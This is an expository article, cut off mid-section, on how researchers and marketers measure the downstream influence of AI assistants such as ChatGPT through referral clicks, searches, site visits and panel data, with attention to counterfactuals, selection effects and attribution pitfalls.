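# Measuring AI assistants' real-world influence from clicks, searches, visits and purchases

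## What it means to measure an assistant's influence from outside

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational product, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions people type or speak. People use assistants for help with writing and programming, and also to ask what to buy, which website to use and which company to trust. The answers to such questions usually name products, websites or companies. Some people then search for one of those names, open a company's website or place an order, which leaves records with search engines, websites, shops and measurement companies. These records make up *downstream telemetry*, the data on what people do outside the assistant after using it. Measuring an assistant's influence from outside means using this data to work out how much of that behavior the assistant's answers caused.

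The company that runs an assistant, called the provider, has the records of its conversations, but other companies have most of the records of what users did next. Hardly anyone has both, which is much of the reason an assistant's influence is hard to measure.

*From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026), a study of brand recommendations, excludes Google's AI Overviews, a related technology that appears above search results, because anyone who reads an Overview has just typed a search. A search for the brand would therefore be part of the setup rather than evidence that the Overview had an effect.

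### How many people use assistants

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users the month before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The figures aren't directly comparable because a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly count misses. Both also come from the companies themselves, and a large audience improves their standing with developers and investors.

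Only some conversations with an assistant might lead to a search or a visit, and the estimated share depends a good deal on how one defines the category. According to the news site Tech Digest, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analyzed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations for a working paper. They classed 24% of conversations in July 2025 as information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier. Graphite, a marketing firm that draws on research published by OpenAI, uses a wider category of "asking" prompts and puts its share at 52%.

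Velasco (2026), in *ChatGPT Comes For Google's Lunch Money With 20% Search Volume Claim*, reports an interview in which Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, said the number of searches in ChatGPT is 20% of Google's. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, note that OpenAI counts only requests for which ChatGPT searches the web, and that the press report of the claim gives no source for Google's number of searches.

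### From an answer to a purchase

Iannelli and Ai use the example of someone who asks ChatGPT which running watch to buy and is told about Garmin, Coros and Polar. The person may never have typed any of those names before. Suppose they remember one, and an hour or a few days later they type "Garmin" into Google, read the company's site, look at the same watch on a retailer's page and buy it. Each step leaves a different record, and different companies hold those records.

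| Step | What it leaves behind | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's answer | The text of the conversation | The provider, and the user in the chat history |
| A remembered name | Nothing | Nobody |
| A search for the name | The query and its time | The search engine |
| A visit to the brand's site or a retailer's page | The page address, the time and sometimes the page the visitor came from | The website |
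| A purchase | An order and a payment | The shop, and the bank or card company |

The empty row is the difficult one. If the person had clicked a link in the answer, the browser would often have sent the assistant's address to the website, which could then have counted the visit as a *referral* from the assistant. But the person remembered the name and searched for it, so Garmin's records will show a visitor from Google. Last-click attribution, the usual marketing practice of crediting a sale to the final link before it, will also credit Google.

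Iannelli and Ai base their case on the claim that ordinary web analytics miss the assistant's part in a sale. Both work for Scrunch AI, which runs a commercial system for measuring what people do after talking to assistants and benefits from this claim. The claim doesn't depend on their data, though, because it follows from how browsers and websites keep records.

People don't always follow the order in the table. In Scrunch AI's data, visits to a brand's own site and visits to a retailer happen alongside each other in no fixed order. The chain can also end at the first step. Shi and colleagues point out that an answer may give people everything they wanted, so they don't visit a site, or may reveal a source worth opening, so they do. A person who asks whether a supplement works, reads that it does not and buys nothing has acted on the answer without leaving any trace outside the assistant.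 Downstream telemetry is therefore better at measuring influence that ends in a search or a sale than influence that ends in a changed opinion or a decision not to buy.

### Influence as a difference

*Influence* is the difference between what people did after an assistant's answer and what they would have done without that answer or with a different one. The *counterfactual* is what they would have done in a world identical to ours except for the answer.

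In an invented example, an assistant tells 100 people about a brand, and 12 of them visit its website within a week. Nine of the 12 would have gone anyway, because they already shop there or a friend had mentioned it. The assistant's influence is the 3 visits that would not have happened without its answer.

In symbols, let $Y_i(\text{answer})$ equal 1 if person $i$ visits the site after the answer and 0 if not, and let $Y_i(\text{no answer})$ be the same person's behavior in the counterfactual. For $N$ people,

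$$\text{influence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[Y_i(\text{answer}) - Y_i(\text{no answer})\right] = 0.12 - 0.09 = 0.03,$$

or 3 percentage points. Nobody can observe both terms for one person. The 12 is a count from a website's records, and the 9 is always an estimate, so most of the argument over any published figure is an argument about the 9.

The result is also a net figure. The average would be the same, 12 visits against 9, whether the answer brought in 3 people and put off nobody, or brought in 5 who would otherwise have stayed away and put off 2 who would have gone.

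The number also depends on the counterfactual. Suppose that if the assistant had recommended a rival instead, only 5 of the 100 would have visited the brand's site. The influence is then 7 visits compared with that answer, but still 3 compared with no answer. A company that wants to know what assistants are worth to it will care about the 3. Someone who worries about the provider's power over its users has more reason to care about the 7, because the provider controls which answer the assistant gives.

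Iannelli and Ai studied cases in which an assistant recommended a brand to a person with no recent recorded contact with it. In 5.5% of these cases, the person visited the brand's site within seven days. To estimate how often this would have happened without the recommendation, they looked at the same people in seven-day windows two, three and four weeks earlier, when the rate was 3.1%. The difference is 2.4 percentage points, so by their estimate more than half of the visits would have happened anyway. The weakness of this method is that it assumes people would otherwise have behaved as they did in the earlier weeks. Someone who asked the assistant because they had just become curious about Garmin would probably have visited Garmin's site more than in an ordinary week, even without an answer. Iannelli and Ai accept that only a randomized experiment could fully rule this out.

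### Influence and steering

*Steering* is influence that moves people toward one option rather than another. If an answer about running watches leads 3 more people in 100 to visit Garmin and 3 fewer to visit Polar, the assistant has steered them. If it leads 3 more people in 100 to visit each watchmaker, it has moved them toward watches without favoring a brand. Steering can help people, as when an assistant sends them away from a fraudulent shop.

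A provider could steer users deliberately by instructing its model to prefer the provider's own shop, or by selling places in the answers. It could also steer them unintentionally, because a model trained on far more text about one brand than about its competitors may name that brand more often. Iannelli and Ai cite research documenting that language models, when used to rank items, favor popular ones and are influenced by an item's position in a list.

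Three extra visits to Garmin can look identical in downstream telemetry whether they result from a contract or an accident of training. Evidence of intent has to come from the provider's instructions to the model, its commercial agreements, its training records, or the testimony of people who work there.

### Clickstream panels

Much of the evidence on what people do after using an assistant comes from *clickstream panels*, which are groups of people or households who agree to let a measurement company record their web browsing. Members usually install software that logs the address and time of each page they open. Shi and colleagues used data from Comscore's US desktop panel for October 2024 through July 2025. The panel had between 168,467 and 238,315 active households a month, and for some analyses they kept only the 45,386 with at least four webpage visits in every month. The data are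 recorded by household, so the browsing of a parent and a teenager who share a computer can be combined in one record.

Raw logs of this kind need a lot of interpretation, because a single page sets off many background requests that no person made, and one ChatGPT conversation can generate many page loads. Shi and colleagues counted a visit only when a page had loaded successfully, and they treated repeated loads of the same conversation as one session unless more than an hour passed between them. The panel contains no prompts, so they couldn't directly tell what a household had asked. For some context, they looked at the other websites the household had opened in the fifteen minutes before and after.

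A *joined panel* fills that gap by recording the same people's assistant conversations and browsing. Scrunch AI's panel does this for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini users in two English-speaking markets. It comes closest to covering the whole chain, but the company keeps the panel's size private because it considers it commercially sensitive, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whom the panel represents.

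Phones are a larger problem. Software on a desktop computer does not record phone use, and conversations in mobile apps produce no web pages for a browser log to capture. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimates that mobile apps account for 83% of AI use worldwide and 75% of monthly sessions in the United States. Google's own account of Gemini also suggests heavy phone use. Most of the app's growth came from installations on Android devices, and 63% of people talk to it aloud, according to Telecompaper's *Google passes 1 bln monthly users for Gemini app*. The Comscore data appear to miss much of this activity. ChatGPT's reach among active households peaked near 7.9% a month, and even Google's stayed near 49%, which is low for a search engine that nearly everyone uses. A desktop panel will also record a person who asks an assistant on a phone and then orders on a laptop as a shopper who did not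 use an assistant.

### Selection effects

A *selection effect* is a difference between groups that arises from who is in them and not from what anyone did to them. It is the commonest way to get the counterfactual wrong. Return to the invented brand, and suppose that an analyst has no means of knowing that 9 of the 100 people would have visited anyway. The analyst finds another 100 people whose assistants never mentioned the brand, and sees that 4 of them visited its site. The apparent effect is 12 − 4 = 8 visits. But the brand tends to come up in conversations with people who already own its products, and such people visit more often whatever an assistant tells them. The 8 breaks down as

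$$12 - 4 = (12 - 9) + (9 - 4) = 3 + 5,$$

with 3 visits of influence and 5 of selection. More data would not help. With a million people in each group the analyst would get the same wrong answer more precisely.

Measuring from outside can wrongly credit an assistant with visits that existing customers would have made anyway. Iannelli and Ai found that many brand mentions are incidental remarks, such as "your Netflix download", to people who plainly use the service already and will next visit it out of habit. Advertising research shows how large such errors can be. In the field experiments that Iannelli and Ai review, non-experimental methods credited advertisements with sales that differed by an order of magnitude from those the advertisements had caused, often because the ads reached people who were about to buy.

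Selection also occurs when people decide whether to use an assistant. A household may start using ChatGPT in the same month that a child starts college, and its browsing would have changed that month anyway. Shi and colleagues therefore supplemented their comparison of earlier and later adopters by using a change whose date OpenAI chose, the opening of ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts on February 5, 2025. The panel is also subject to selection, because people who let a company log their browsing may differ from people who refuse. Shi and colleagues weighted their households by age and income to match the US population, but this cannot correct for differences in, for example, how much people care about privacy.

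### Other ways to study an assistant's effects

Researchers also use other methods, each covering a different part of the chain. An *output audit* sends prompts to an assistant and records the answers. Because the auditor can ask the same question a thousand times and change one word at a time, an audit is a good way to find out whether an assistant favors a brand. But no customer reads the answers, so the auditor can't tell whether the favoritism changes what anyone does.

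In laboratory persuasion experiments, researchers recruit participants, assign them at random to different conversations, and then ask what they believe or would choose. Random assignment provides a counterfactual because the groups differ only by chance before the conversation starts. However, the participants know that they are in a study, and they can say they would choose a watch without having to pay for it.

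Providers can analyze their own conversation logs, as OpenAI did with Deming. OpenAI now also publishes regular statistics as OpenAI Signals, and its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) uses aggregated data from individual plans to track how often people use ChatGPT and for what. These logs contain far more real questions and answers than any panel. However, they mostly don't show what users do after leaving for a search engine or a shop, and the provider decides which results to release. Downstream telemetry starts at about the point where the user leaves and records real choices, often involving real money, but it doesn't include the assistant's earlier answer unless it comes from a joined panel.

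## Clicks on links in an assistant's answers

A referral is a visit that begins with a click on a link in an assistant's answer. Referrals connect an assistant to a website more directly than any other recorded data on what users do after getting an answer. Most published figures on "AI traffic" are counts of referrals, and nearly all of the detailed evidence concerns ChatGPT.

### How a website recognizes a visit from ChatGPT

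Suppose ChatGPT answers the question about running watches with a link to Garmin's site, and the user clicks it. The browser's request to Garmin's server includes short lines of information called HTTP headers. One of these, the *referrer*, gives the address the user came from. When a link leads to a different site, most browsers shorten this address to the name of the original site, so Garmin learns that the visitor came from chatgpt.com but not what the person asked.

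The link can also contain a *campaign tag*, a piece of text at the end of a web address that identifies where the link appeared. Marketers have long used such tags, for example to distinguish clicks in a newsletter from clicks on an advertisement. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, ChatGPT adds the tag `utm_source=chatgpt.com` to its referral links. Because the tag is part of the address, it reaches the website even if the browser leaves out the referrer.

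Analytics software on the website then assigns the visit to a category. Google Analytics used to put visits from chatbots under "Referral", along with clicks from blogs and news sites, as Search Engine Journal explains. On May 13, 2026, Google (2026) added an "AI Assistant" category for visits whose referrer matches an assistant it recognizes. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, found five assistants in Google's documentation: ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Copilot and Grok. Visits from Perplexity, an AI search service, still went under "Referral", so a site's reported AI traffic depends partly on which assistants Google lists.

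Many visits reach the analytics software without a label showing where they came from. Hardal's *Track ChatGPT Referrals & Leads with Cookieless Analytics*, a vendor's guide, warns that a visit from ChatGPT may arrive with a referrer, a tag, both or neither, and that nobody can reconstruct a marker that was never sent. "Direct" in the table below is the usual category for visits with no known source.

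| What the user does | What reaches the website | Usual category |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks a tagged link in a browser | The referrer and the tag | ChatGPT or AI Assistant |
| Taps a tagged link in a phone app | Often only the tag | ChatGPT, if the software reads the tag |
| Clicks an untagged link in a browser that withholds the referrer | Neither | Direct |
| Copies an untagged address into a new window | Neither | Direct |
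| Remembers the name and searches for it later | The search engine's address | Organic search |

A website can also overcount clicks from ChatGPT. If someone emails a tagged link to a friend, the friend's visit will look like a click in ChatGPT. But lost labels are probably much more common, so a website's count is best read as a minimum.

Changing the labels can also change the count, even when users' behavior stays the same. In June 2025, ChatGPT began tagging the links in the "More" section of its answers. PPC Land's *ChatGPT adds UTM parameters to More links for better analytics tracking* reports that analytics software had previously counted clicks on those links as direct visits. A site that received the same number of visitors from that section before and after the change would have recorded more ChatGPT traffic afterward.

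### How often people click

A website's records include only people who arrived, so they can't show how many conversations ended without a click. Shi and colleagues had data on those conversations too, because their Comscore panel recorded households' use of ChatGPT as well as their visits to other sites.

Each ChatGPT conversation has its own identifier in its web address, which Shi and colleagues used to count conversations. They chose a one-hour boundary between sessions based on the time between a household's page loads. The median gap was 13 seconds when a household loaded the same conversation twice in a row, and about 82 minutes when it opened a different conversation in between. A one-hour boundary separates these two patterns fairly well. It divided 263,008 conversations into 409,133 sessions, and a half-hour boundary would have produced only 4.9% more sessions.

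They then looked for *clean referrals*, which are page loads on outside websites whose referrer is ChatGPT or Google. They excluded 147 domains that handle things like sign-ins, advertising and technical infrastructure, as well as search engines and the services they host, such as Google Docs. They matched each remaining visit to the household's most recently opened conversation or, for Google, its most recent search. The filtering was necessary because 84.7% of the raw records with a ChatGPT or other OpenAI referrer were background requests for data.

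Referral incidence is then

$$\text{referral incidence} = \frac{\text{sessions (or queries) with at least one clean referral}}{\text{all sessions (or queries)}}.$$

The click rate was 5.4% for ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% for Google queries. ChatGPT's monthly rate rose from about 2.6% to a peak of about 6.7% during the ten-month period. OpenAI extended web search from paying subscribers to all users in the same period.

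Comparing ChatGPT sessions with Google queries understates the gap in referrals, because a session can contain a dozen messages, each roughly comparable to a query. In July 2025, the only month with good data on individual messages, a referral followed 1.3% of messages. When Shi and colleagues grouped Google queries into sessions, more than half of the sessions in every category they examined led to a referral.

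The choice of Google figure matters more. Shi and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked a traditional link on 15% of Google result pages without an AI summary. With Pew's figure, Google's lead would be about three to one instead of nearly six to one, though the two studies define a click differently and cover different people.

People also use the two services for different things. Someone who asks ChatGPT to shorten a cover letter has no reason to open a website, and many such answers contain no links. Shi and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing the services within the same households and adjusting for the calendar week, which left a gap of 29.0 percentage points. They also compared sessions with similar surrounding browsing, such as visits to programming sites, and the gap again barely changed. But nearby browsing only roughly indicates what someone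 asked. A programmer with documentation open in another tab may still ask ChatGPT to write code and Google to find a page.

How often people clicked varied with what else they were browsing. Referrals followed 13.6% of ChatGPT sessions near visits to developer sites, 12.9% of those near academic sites and 9.5% of those near consumer-brand sites. People often used ChatGPT while browsing reference sites but seldom clicked through from it, presumably because an answer can supply a definition or an explanation in full.

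Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded referral from it, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google. The contrast is less informative than it looks. The panel contains only about 7 ChatGPT sessions per household using it, against about 211 Google queries. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of a referral, a household with 7.2 sessions would have none with probability

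$$(1-0.054)^{7.2} \approx 0.67.$$

So light use and a low click rate could explain most of the 74.4%, even if few people make a point of never clicking.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. Shi and colleagues count 168,111 clean referral visits from ChatGPT, but 5.4% of 409,133 sessions is only about 22,000. If all the visits came from those sessions, they would average between seven and eight visits each, compared with 1.6 for Google. A few very busy sessions could explain this. Alternatively, some visits may have come from conversations the panel didn't record, in which case the true incidence would be higher than 5.4%. This second explanation is plausible because the panel captured very few conversations by people without accounts.

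### Where the clicks go

To compare destinations, Shi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o model sort 4,266 domains by content and by source of income. One of the three researchers also sorted 100 of the domains without seeing the model's labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 79% of the domains on content and 87% on source of income. The researchers compared content using only the 3,245 domains for which the model reported high confidence.

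| Type of website | Share of ChatGPT referrals minus share of Google referrals |
|---|---|
| Reference and knowledge | +13.1 points |
| Online tools and software | +8.8 points |
| Academic research | +5.4 points |
| Developer and technical | +4.7 points |
| Social media, including video sites | −15.7 points |
| Sites that depend on advertising (a separate classification) | −27.5 points |

The mix of sites in this table depends on what people use each service for as well as what each service offers them, so it shouldn't be read as a list of ChatGPT's preferences. Many people type "youtube" into Google because it is quicker than typing the address, which counts as a referral from Google to a site they had already decided to visit. Few people would open ChatGPT for that. The mix still matters to publishers that depend on advertising, because they get a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals whatever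 the reason.

Shi and colleagues also asked whether the referrals pile up on a few sites. They used a normalized Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that economists apply to markets. If $s_d$ is the share of referrals that goes to website $d$, and $n$ is the number of websites that receive any, then

$$H^* = \frac{\sum_{d=1}^{n} s_d^2 - \frac{1}{n}}{1-\frac{1}{n}}, \qquad n \geq 2.$$

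Squaring the shares gives large sites extra weight. The index is 0 when every site receives the same number of referrals and approaches 1 when a single site receives nearly all of them. For all households together, the index was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google, about three and a half times as high. Reddit, Amazon and TikTok were among the large sites that received a bigger share of Google's referrals than of ChatGPT's.

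The pattern was different within households. Shi and colleagues calculated the index for each household in each week. When they included households with only one or two referrals from each service, they found no difference between the services. Among households with at least ten referrals from each, ChatGPT's index was 0.056 higher than Google's, which averaged 0.077. These active households spread their ChatGPT clicks over fewer sites, or less evenly, than their Google clicks.

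Both results can hold at once if households concentrate on different sites. For example, four hypothetical households might each make ten visits from ChatGPT and ten from Google. Each household makes eight of its ChatGPT visits to one specialist site and two to another, and no other household visits either site. Each makes four of its Google visits to YouTube and two to each of three sites that no other household visits.

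| | ChatGPT | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Index for each household | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Index for all four together | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Each household's visits from ChatGPT are heavily concentrated on a few sites, but those sites differ between households, so the combined visits look dispersed. Visits from Google are spread more evenly within each household, but YouTube is a common destination across households. Shi and colleagues offer this as an explanation consistent with their data. A low concentration index for all households combined is therefore poor evidence that an assistant gives each person a wide choice.

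### Why Semrush finds so many clicks going to Google

A study by Semrush, which sells marketing software and data, seems to contradict the finding that ChatGPT's referrals are dispersed. Goodwin reports in *One in five ChatGPT clicks go to Google* that Google received 21.6% of the referrals and the top ten domains received just over 30%. Goodwin edits Search Engine Land, which Semrush owns. The study used more than a billion lines of US browsing data from October 2024 to February 2026.

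Most of the conflict comes from the definition of a referral. Shi and colleagues removed search engines from their list of destinations, so a click from ChatGPT to Google doesn't appear in their results. Google's share in the Semrush study alone would add $0.216^2 \approx 0.047$ to the sum of squares, more than eight times the ChatGPT index that Shi and colleagues report. Without Google, the Semrush figures also look dispersed, since the other nine domains in the top ten together receive roughly 9% of referrals, an average of about 1% each.

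The datasets also cover different periods. Shi and colleagues' data end in July 2025, while Google's share in the Semrush data grew from roughly 14% at the start to more than 21% by early 2026, according to Exposure Ninja's *ChatGPT Sends 21% of Its Traffic to Google* (2026). MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries* reports that Semrush covers phones as well as desktop computers.

Goodwin also reports that ChatGPT searched the web for 34.5% of queries, down from 46% in late 2024. Referrals nonetheless grew by 206% between January 2025 and January 2026. The number of domains that received any referrals peaked at around 260,000 in 2025 and then settled near 170,000. The clicks to Google are hard to interpret without seeing the conversations, because some people may be checking an answer and others looking for a shop.

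### The link change of May 2026

On May 7, 2026, ChatGPT began linking the brand names in its answers to the brands' homepages. Profound, which sells tracking of AI answers and the traffic they produce, compares answers about the best online learning platforms from before and after the change. The earlier answer put brand names in bold and linked only to its sources, while the later one linked each name to the brand's own site. The share of ChatGPT answers containing a web address rose the same day from about 4.5% to between 20% and 24%. Qwairy, another tracking firm, found a smaller share but a similar jump in more than 140,000 answers, with brand links in 0.4% of answers before the change and 6.2% after (Zbylut, 2026, *What ChatGPT's May 2026 Update Means for Your Brand's Website Traffic*).

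Referrals also jumped. Similarweb's *ChatGPT Referral Traffic Near Triples Overnight* uses the company's desktop panel to compare the week from April 30 to May 6 with the week from May 7 to May 13.

| Similarweb's measure | Before May 7 | From May 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Total referrals | Baseline | +157.7% |
| Referrals to homepages | Baseline | +354.7% |
| Homepages' share of referrals | 26–32% | About 60% |
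| Pages viewed per visit | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The number in the last row would probably rise even if interest stayed the same, because a person who lands on a homepage has to open more pages to find anything. Similarweb instead presents it as a sign that the extra visitors were interested.

Other firms found smaller increases. Profound reports a rise of 60–65% across the brand websites it monitors. Deda (2026), of the marketing software firm SE Ranking, used Google Analytics data from 101,574 websites and found that ChatGPT supplied 0.32% of their traffic in May, compared with 0.23% the month before. Without rounding, its share grew by 36.7%. May included six days before the change, but this explains little of the gap, because a rise of about 46% on May 7 would have produced the same monthly average. The choice of websites probably explains more, since a blog gains nothing when brand names become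 links to brands' homepages. All of these companies sell tools for tracking AI traffic, so they benefit if customers believe that such traffic is growing.

Google Analytics introduced its new category six days after the link change, so relabeling may have inflated the counts. seoClarity, another vendor, argues that it didn't, because a new label should also have affected referrals from Gemini and Claude. In its data, those rose 8% and 16% in June, while ChatGPT's rose 130%. Similarweb's panel is stronger evidence against relabeling, because the jump there came before the new category existed. However, an overnight link change in early May should have raised referrals mostly in May, so to explain the June rise, seoClarity has to assume that OpenAI released the change gradually.

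A harder problem is that ChatGPT's default model changed in the same week. OpenAI began replacing it with GPT-5.5 Instant on May 5, and the new model was due to reach all users within two days, according to ForkLog (2026). A new model may search the web more often or recommend different companies. Similarweb's numbers also suggest that the homepage links don't explain all of the growth. If total referrals grew by 157.7% and homepages ended with 60% of them, visits to all other pages must have grown by around two-fifths or more.

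Profound states that the model "didn't change who it was recommending", but the only evidence it shows is the example about learning platforms, so the recommendations may also have changed when the links did in May 2026. There is still good reason to think that design alone can change referral counts. The number of answers with links rose about fivefold in a day, the extra visits went mainly to the pages those links opened, and nothing about the new model would obviously send people to homepages in particular.

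Links and recommendations have moved in opposite directions at other times. *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* (Halliday, 2026) reports that in early 2026, after OpenAI introduced advertisements, the number of citations in ChatGPT's answers to brand questions fell by 41% before recovering by March, and the model mentioned brands more often while linking less. In August 2026, Searchable, which tracks brands in AI answers, found that citations within the text rose from 0.49 to 0.82 per answer while the rate at which answers mentioned brands fell from 40.5% to 37.6%. An analyst with only referral counts could easily have misjudged brand recommendations in both periods.

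Referrals can also fall sharply. In a sample from the marketing firm Previsible, monthly referrals from ChatGPT fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in November 2025, while those from other assistants held steady. Previsible's co-founder wrote in Search Engine Land that a change to the model was the likely cause.

Because of these changes, the 5.4% that Shi and colleagues found describes ChatGPT only as it was up to July 2025. The incidence is probably higher now. If it had grown in proportion to Similarweb's count, it would be about 14%, still less than half the Google figure in Shi and colleagues' study.

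### Referral counts and steering

The number of referrals a brand receives is the product of four quantities:

$$R_b = N_b \times \ell_b \times c_b \times m_b.$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of answers that recommend brand $b$, $\ell_b$ is the share of those answers that link to it, $c_b$ is the average number of clicks per answer with a link, and $m_b$ is the share of clicks that arrive with a recognizable label. Only $N_b$ measures how often the assistant recommends the brand. The May 2026 change raised $\ell_b$, and the new tags in June 2025 raised $m_b$.

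If an assistant recommends Garmin and Polar in 10,000 answers each and links to each brand in 5% of those answers, it provides 500 links per brand. If people click 10% of the links and 80% of those clicks keep their label, each company counts 40 referrals. If the assistant then starts linking to Garmin in 25% of the answers that recommend it, Garmin's count rises to 200 while Polar's stays at 40, even though the assistant still recommends both brands equally often.

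Whether the assistant has now steered anyone depends on what the extra 160 visitors would otherwise have done. If they would all have typed "Garmin" into Google, the links have only changed how Garmin's reports classify their visits. If some would have bought a Polar, or nothing, the links have steered them, even though the text of the answers was neutral. Referral counts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires data on searches and on visits that arrive by other routes, as well as a comparison group that did not see the links.

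An unequal spread of links across an industry is therefore worth noting in itself. Profound found that daily referrals rose by about 60% for financial companies after May 7 and by much more for business software companies, but stayed flat for retailers. Profound suggests that ChatGPT handles shopping questions through a separate product display, which did not get the new links. A retailer that saw companies in other industries gain could suspect bias against shops, but the cause may have been that OpenAI redesigned a different part of the interface.

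Referral counts are more useful when the other quantities can be held fixed. Suppose an output audit shows that an assistant names Garmin and another watchmaker equally often and links to both in the same way, but Garmin's share of their combined referrals doubles. The audit rules out a change in $N_b$ and $\ell_b$ for the audited questions. The remaining explanations are a change in who is asking, in how warmly the answers describe each brand, or in how many clicks keep their labels. An investigator could check each of these against the text of the answers and the websites' logs.

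## Searches and visits in the days after a recommendation

Someone who remembers a brand from an assistant's answer and searches for it the next day won't appear in any count of referrals, but a survey can reach them. In July 2026, Semrush and Exploding Topics surveyed American adults, and 57.5% of those who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The same share said they had decided against a purchase because of what a chatbot told them. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) points out that these are recollections covering all of a person's chatbot use, and that one person can report both buying something and deciding against a purchase. The survey also doesn't measure how many of the buyers would have bought the same thing anyway.

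With a joined panel, researchers can use records of what people did instead of relying on what they remember. Scrunch AI and Similarweb have both used such panels to follow people for a week after an assistant recommended a brand to them.

### How Scrunch AI's study works

*The New Shape of Search* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) describes how Scrunch AI's panel collects its data. Software on the devices of volunteers in the United States and Great Britain keeps one log of the time and domain of each page opened in the browser, and another of the time of each message to and from an assistant's website. It doesn't capture conversations in phone apps. For their study of brand recommendations, Iannelli and Ai also analyzed the text of the answers and the addresses of retailers' pages.

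Each row of their data combines one person, one answer and one brand, so an answer that names Garmin, Coros and Polar produces three rows. They took the brands from a list of well-known consumer names that rarely mean anything else. For each row, they checked whether the person did any of three things in the next seven days:

- searched Google for a phrase containing the brand's name;
- visited the brand's own website;
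- opened a page on a retailer's website whose address contains the brand's name.

Retailer visits are the closest measure to a purchase in the data, because the panel doesn't record orders. The measured effect depends heavily on how much of the web address is used. A visit to amazon.com could be for any product, but the full address of a product page often includes the brand. When Iannelli and Ai used only the site's name, they found almost no effect on retailer visits (0.11 percentage points across all mentions). With the full address, they found an effect of 0.52 points. Even this method misses product pages whose address contains only a code number.

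### The lift formula

Iannelli and Ai's baseline, as mentioned earlier, is the same people's behavior in the weeks starting 14, 21 and 28 days before the answer. If $T$ is the time of the answer in days, and $Y_{irb}$ equals 1 when person $i$ does the thing in question at least once for brand $b$ (named in answer $r$) during the stated period, the lift is

$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,r,b)\in E}\left[Y_{irb}(T,\;T+7) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k\in\{14,21,28\}} Y_{irb}(T-k,\;T-k+7)\right],$$

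where $E$ is the set of rows in the analysis. A person who searched for Garmin in one of the three earlier weeks and again after the answer adds $1 - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$ to the sum. A person who searched in one of the earlier weeks but not afterward subtracts $\frac{1}{3}$. All the windows have to be equally long, because a person has more chances to search in a week than in a day.

The formula skips the week just before the answer. Iannelli and Ai used that week to decide whom to include. Their main result covers only people who had no recorded search for the brand, visit to its site or visit to a retailer's page about it during that week. They call these people "non-customers", though some may still own a Garmin watch, buy in physical shops or use the brand's phone app.

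A small language model then labeled each mention as a recommendation ("consider the Garmin Forerunner"), a neutral reference or a warning. Fewer than one in ten mentions were recommendations. When a stronger model relabeled a sample, 90% of its labels matched, but about a quarter of the mentions it labeled as recommendations had originally been labeled neutral. These errors mix recommendations with neutral mentions, so they probably make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it is.

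| Within seven days, the person | Earlier weeks | After the answer | Lift in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **After a recommendation** | | | |
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 4.3 (3.1 to 5.5) |
| Visited the brand's own site | 3.1% | 5.5% | 2.4 (1.4 to 3.5) |
| Opened a retailer's page about it | 0.8% | 1.8% | 1.0 (0.3 to 1.7) |
| **After a neutral mention** | | | |
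| Searched Google for the brand | 2.5% | 4.3% | 1.8 |
| Visited the brand's own site | 2.7% | 3.8% | 1.1 |
| Opened a retailer's page about it | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.3 |

Slightly more than 7% of people searched for the recommended brand. If the estimate is right, it takes about 23 recommendations for one extra person to search for the brand, and about 42 for one extra person to visit its site.

A recommendation had two to three times the lift of a neutral mention. The recommendation itself may not account for all of that difference, because assistants recommend brands mostly when people are deciding what to buy, and such people are more likely to look at brands whatever the assistant says.

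Iannelli and Ai also report that the effect "strengthens" when they require 28 days without any contact with the brand instead of seven, with lifts of 5.4 points for searches, 4.5 for site visits and 1.0 for retailer pages. This check adds no support for a causal effect, because the baseline windows all fall within those 28 days, so the stricter rule sets the baseline to zero by definition. The new lifts are just the shares of people who acted after the answer, and they are lower than the matching shares in the table (7.2%, 5.5% and 1.8%).

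### Why counting every mention misleads

If one includes every mention, even those shown to people who had recently visited the brand's site, searches rose by 2.1 points, site visits by 2.4 and retailer visits by 0.5. But visits to the brand's site were already 1.7 points above the baseline in the three days before the assistant mentioned it. Visits to similar brands that the answer didn't mention stayed flat.

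An answer can't cause visits that came before it, and many of these people are existing customers who would have visited the site that week anyway. After subtracting the earlier rise and the change for unmentioned brands, Iannelli and Ai find an increase of about 0.5 points in site visits and 0.1 in retailer visits. So the 2.4 points for all mentions and the 2.4 points for recommendations to non-customers match only by coincidence.

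They also looked separately at existing customers, defined as people who had visited the brand's site or a retailer's page about it between 29 and 56 days before the answer. In the three days after a mention, these people's visits to the brand's site were 4.7 points above the baseline, but only 0.4 points above the three days before the mention. Anyone comparing visits only with the distant baseline would have attributed to the assistant an increase more than ten times as large as the one that followed the mention.

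This is why the main result excludes people with recent contact. The exclusion also makes the chart of non-customers' visits perfectly flat in the week before the answer, because anyone who visited that week is left out. The contrast with the jump afterward is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Iannelli and Ai acknowledge this and rely on other comparisons instead.

### Brands that the answer did not name

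People also browse more in general around the time they use an assistant. In the day after conversations that weren't about shopping, visits to retailers of any kind rose by 3.3 points, and visits to news, social media and video sites rose by about 8 points. Some of the lift for a recommended brand could come from this extra browsing, or from an interest in running watches that would have benefited every watchmaker.

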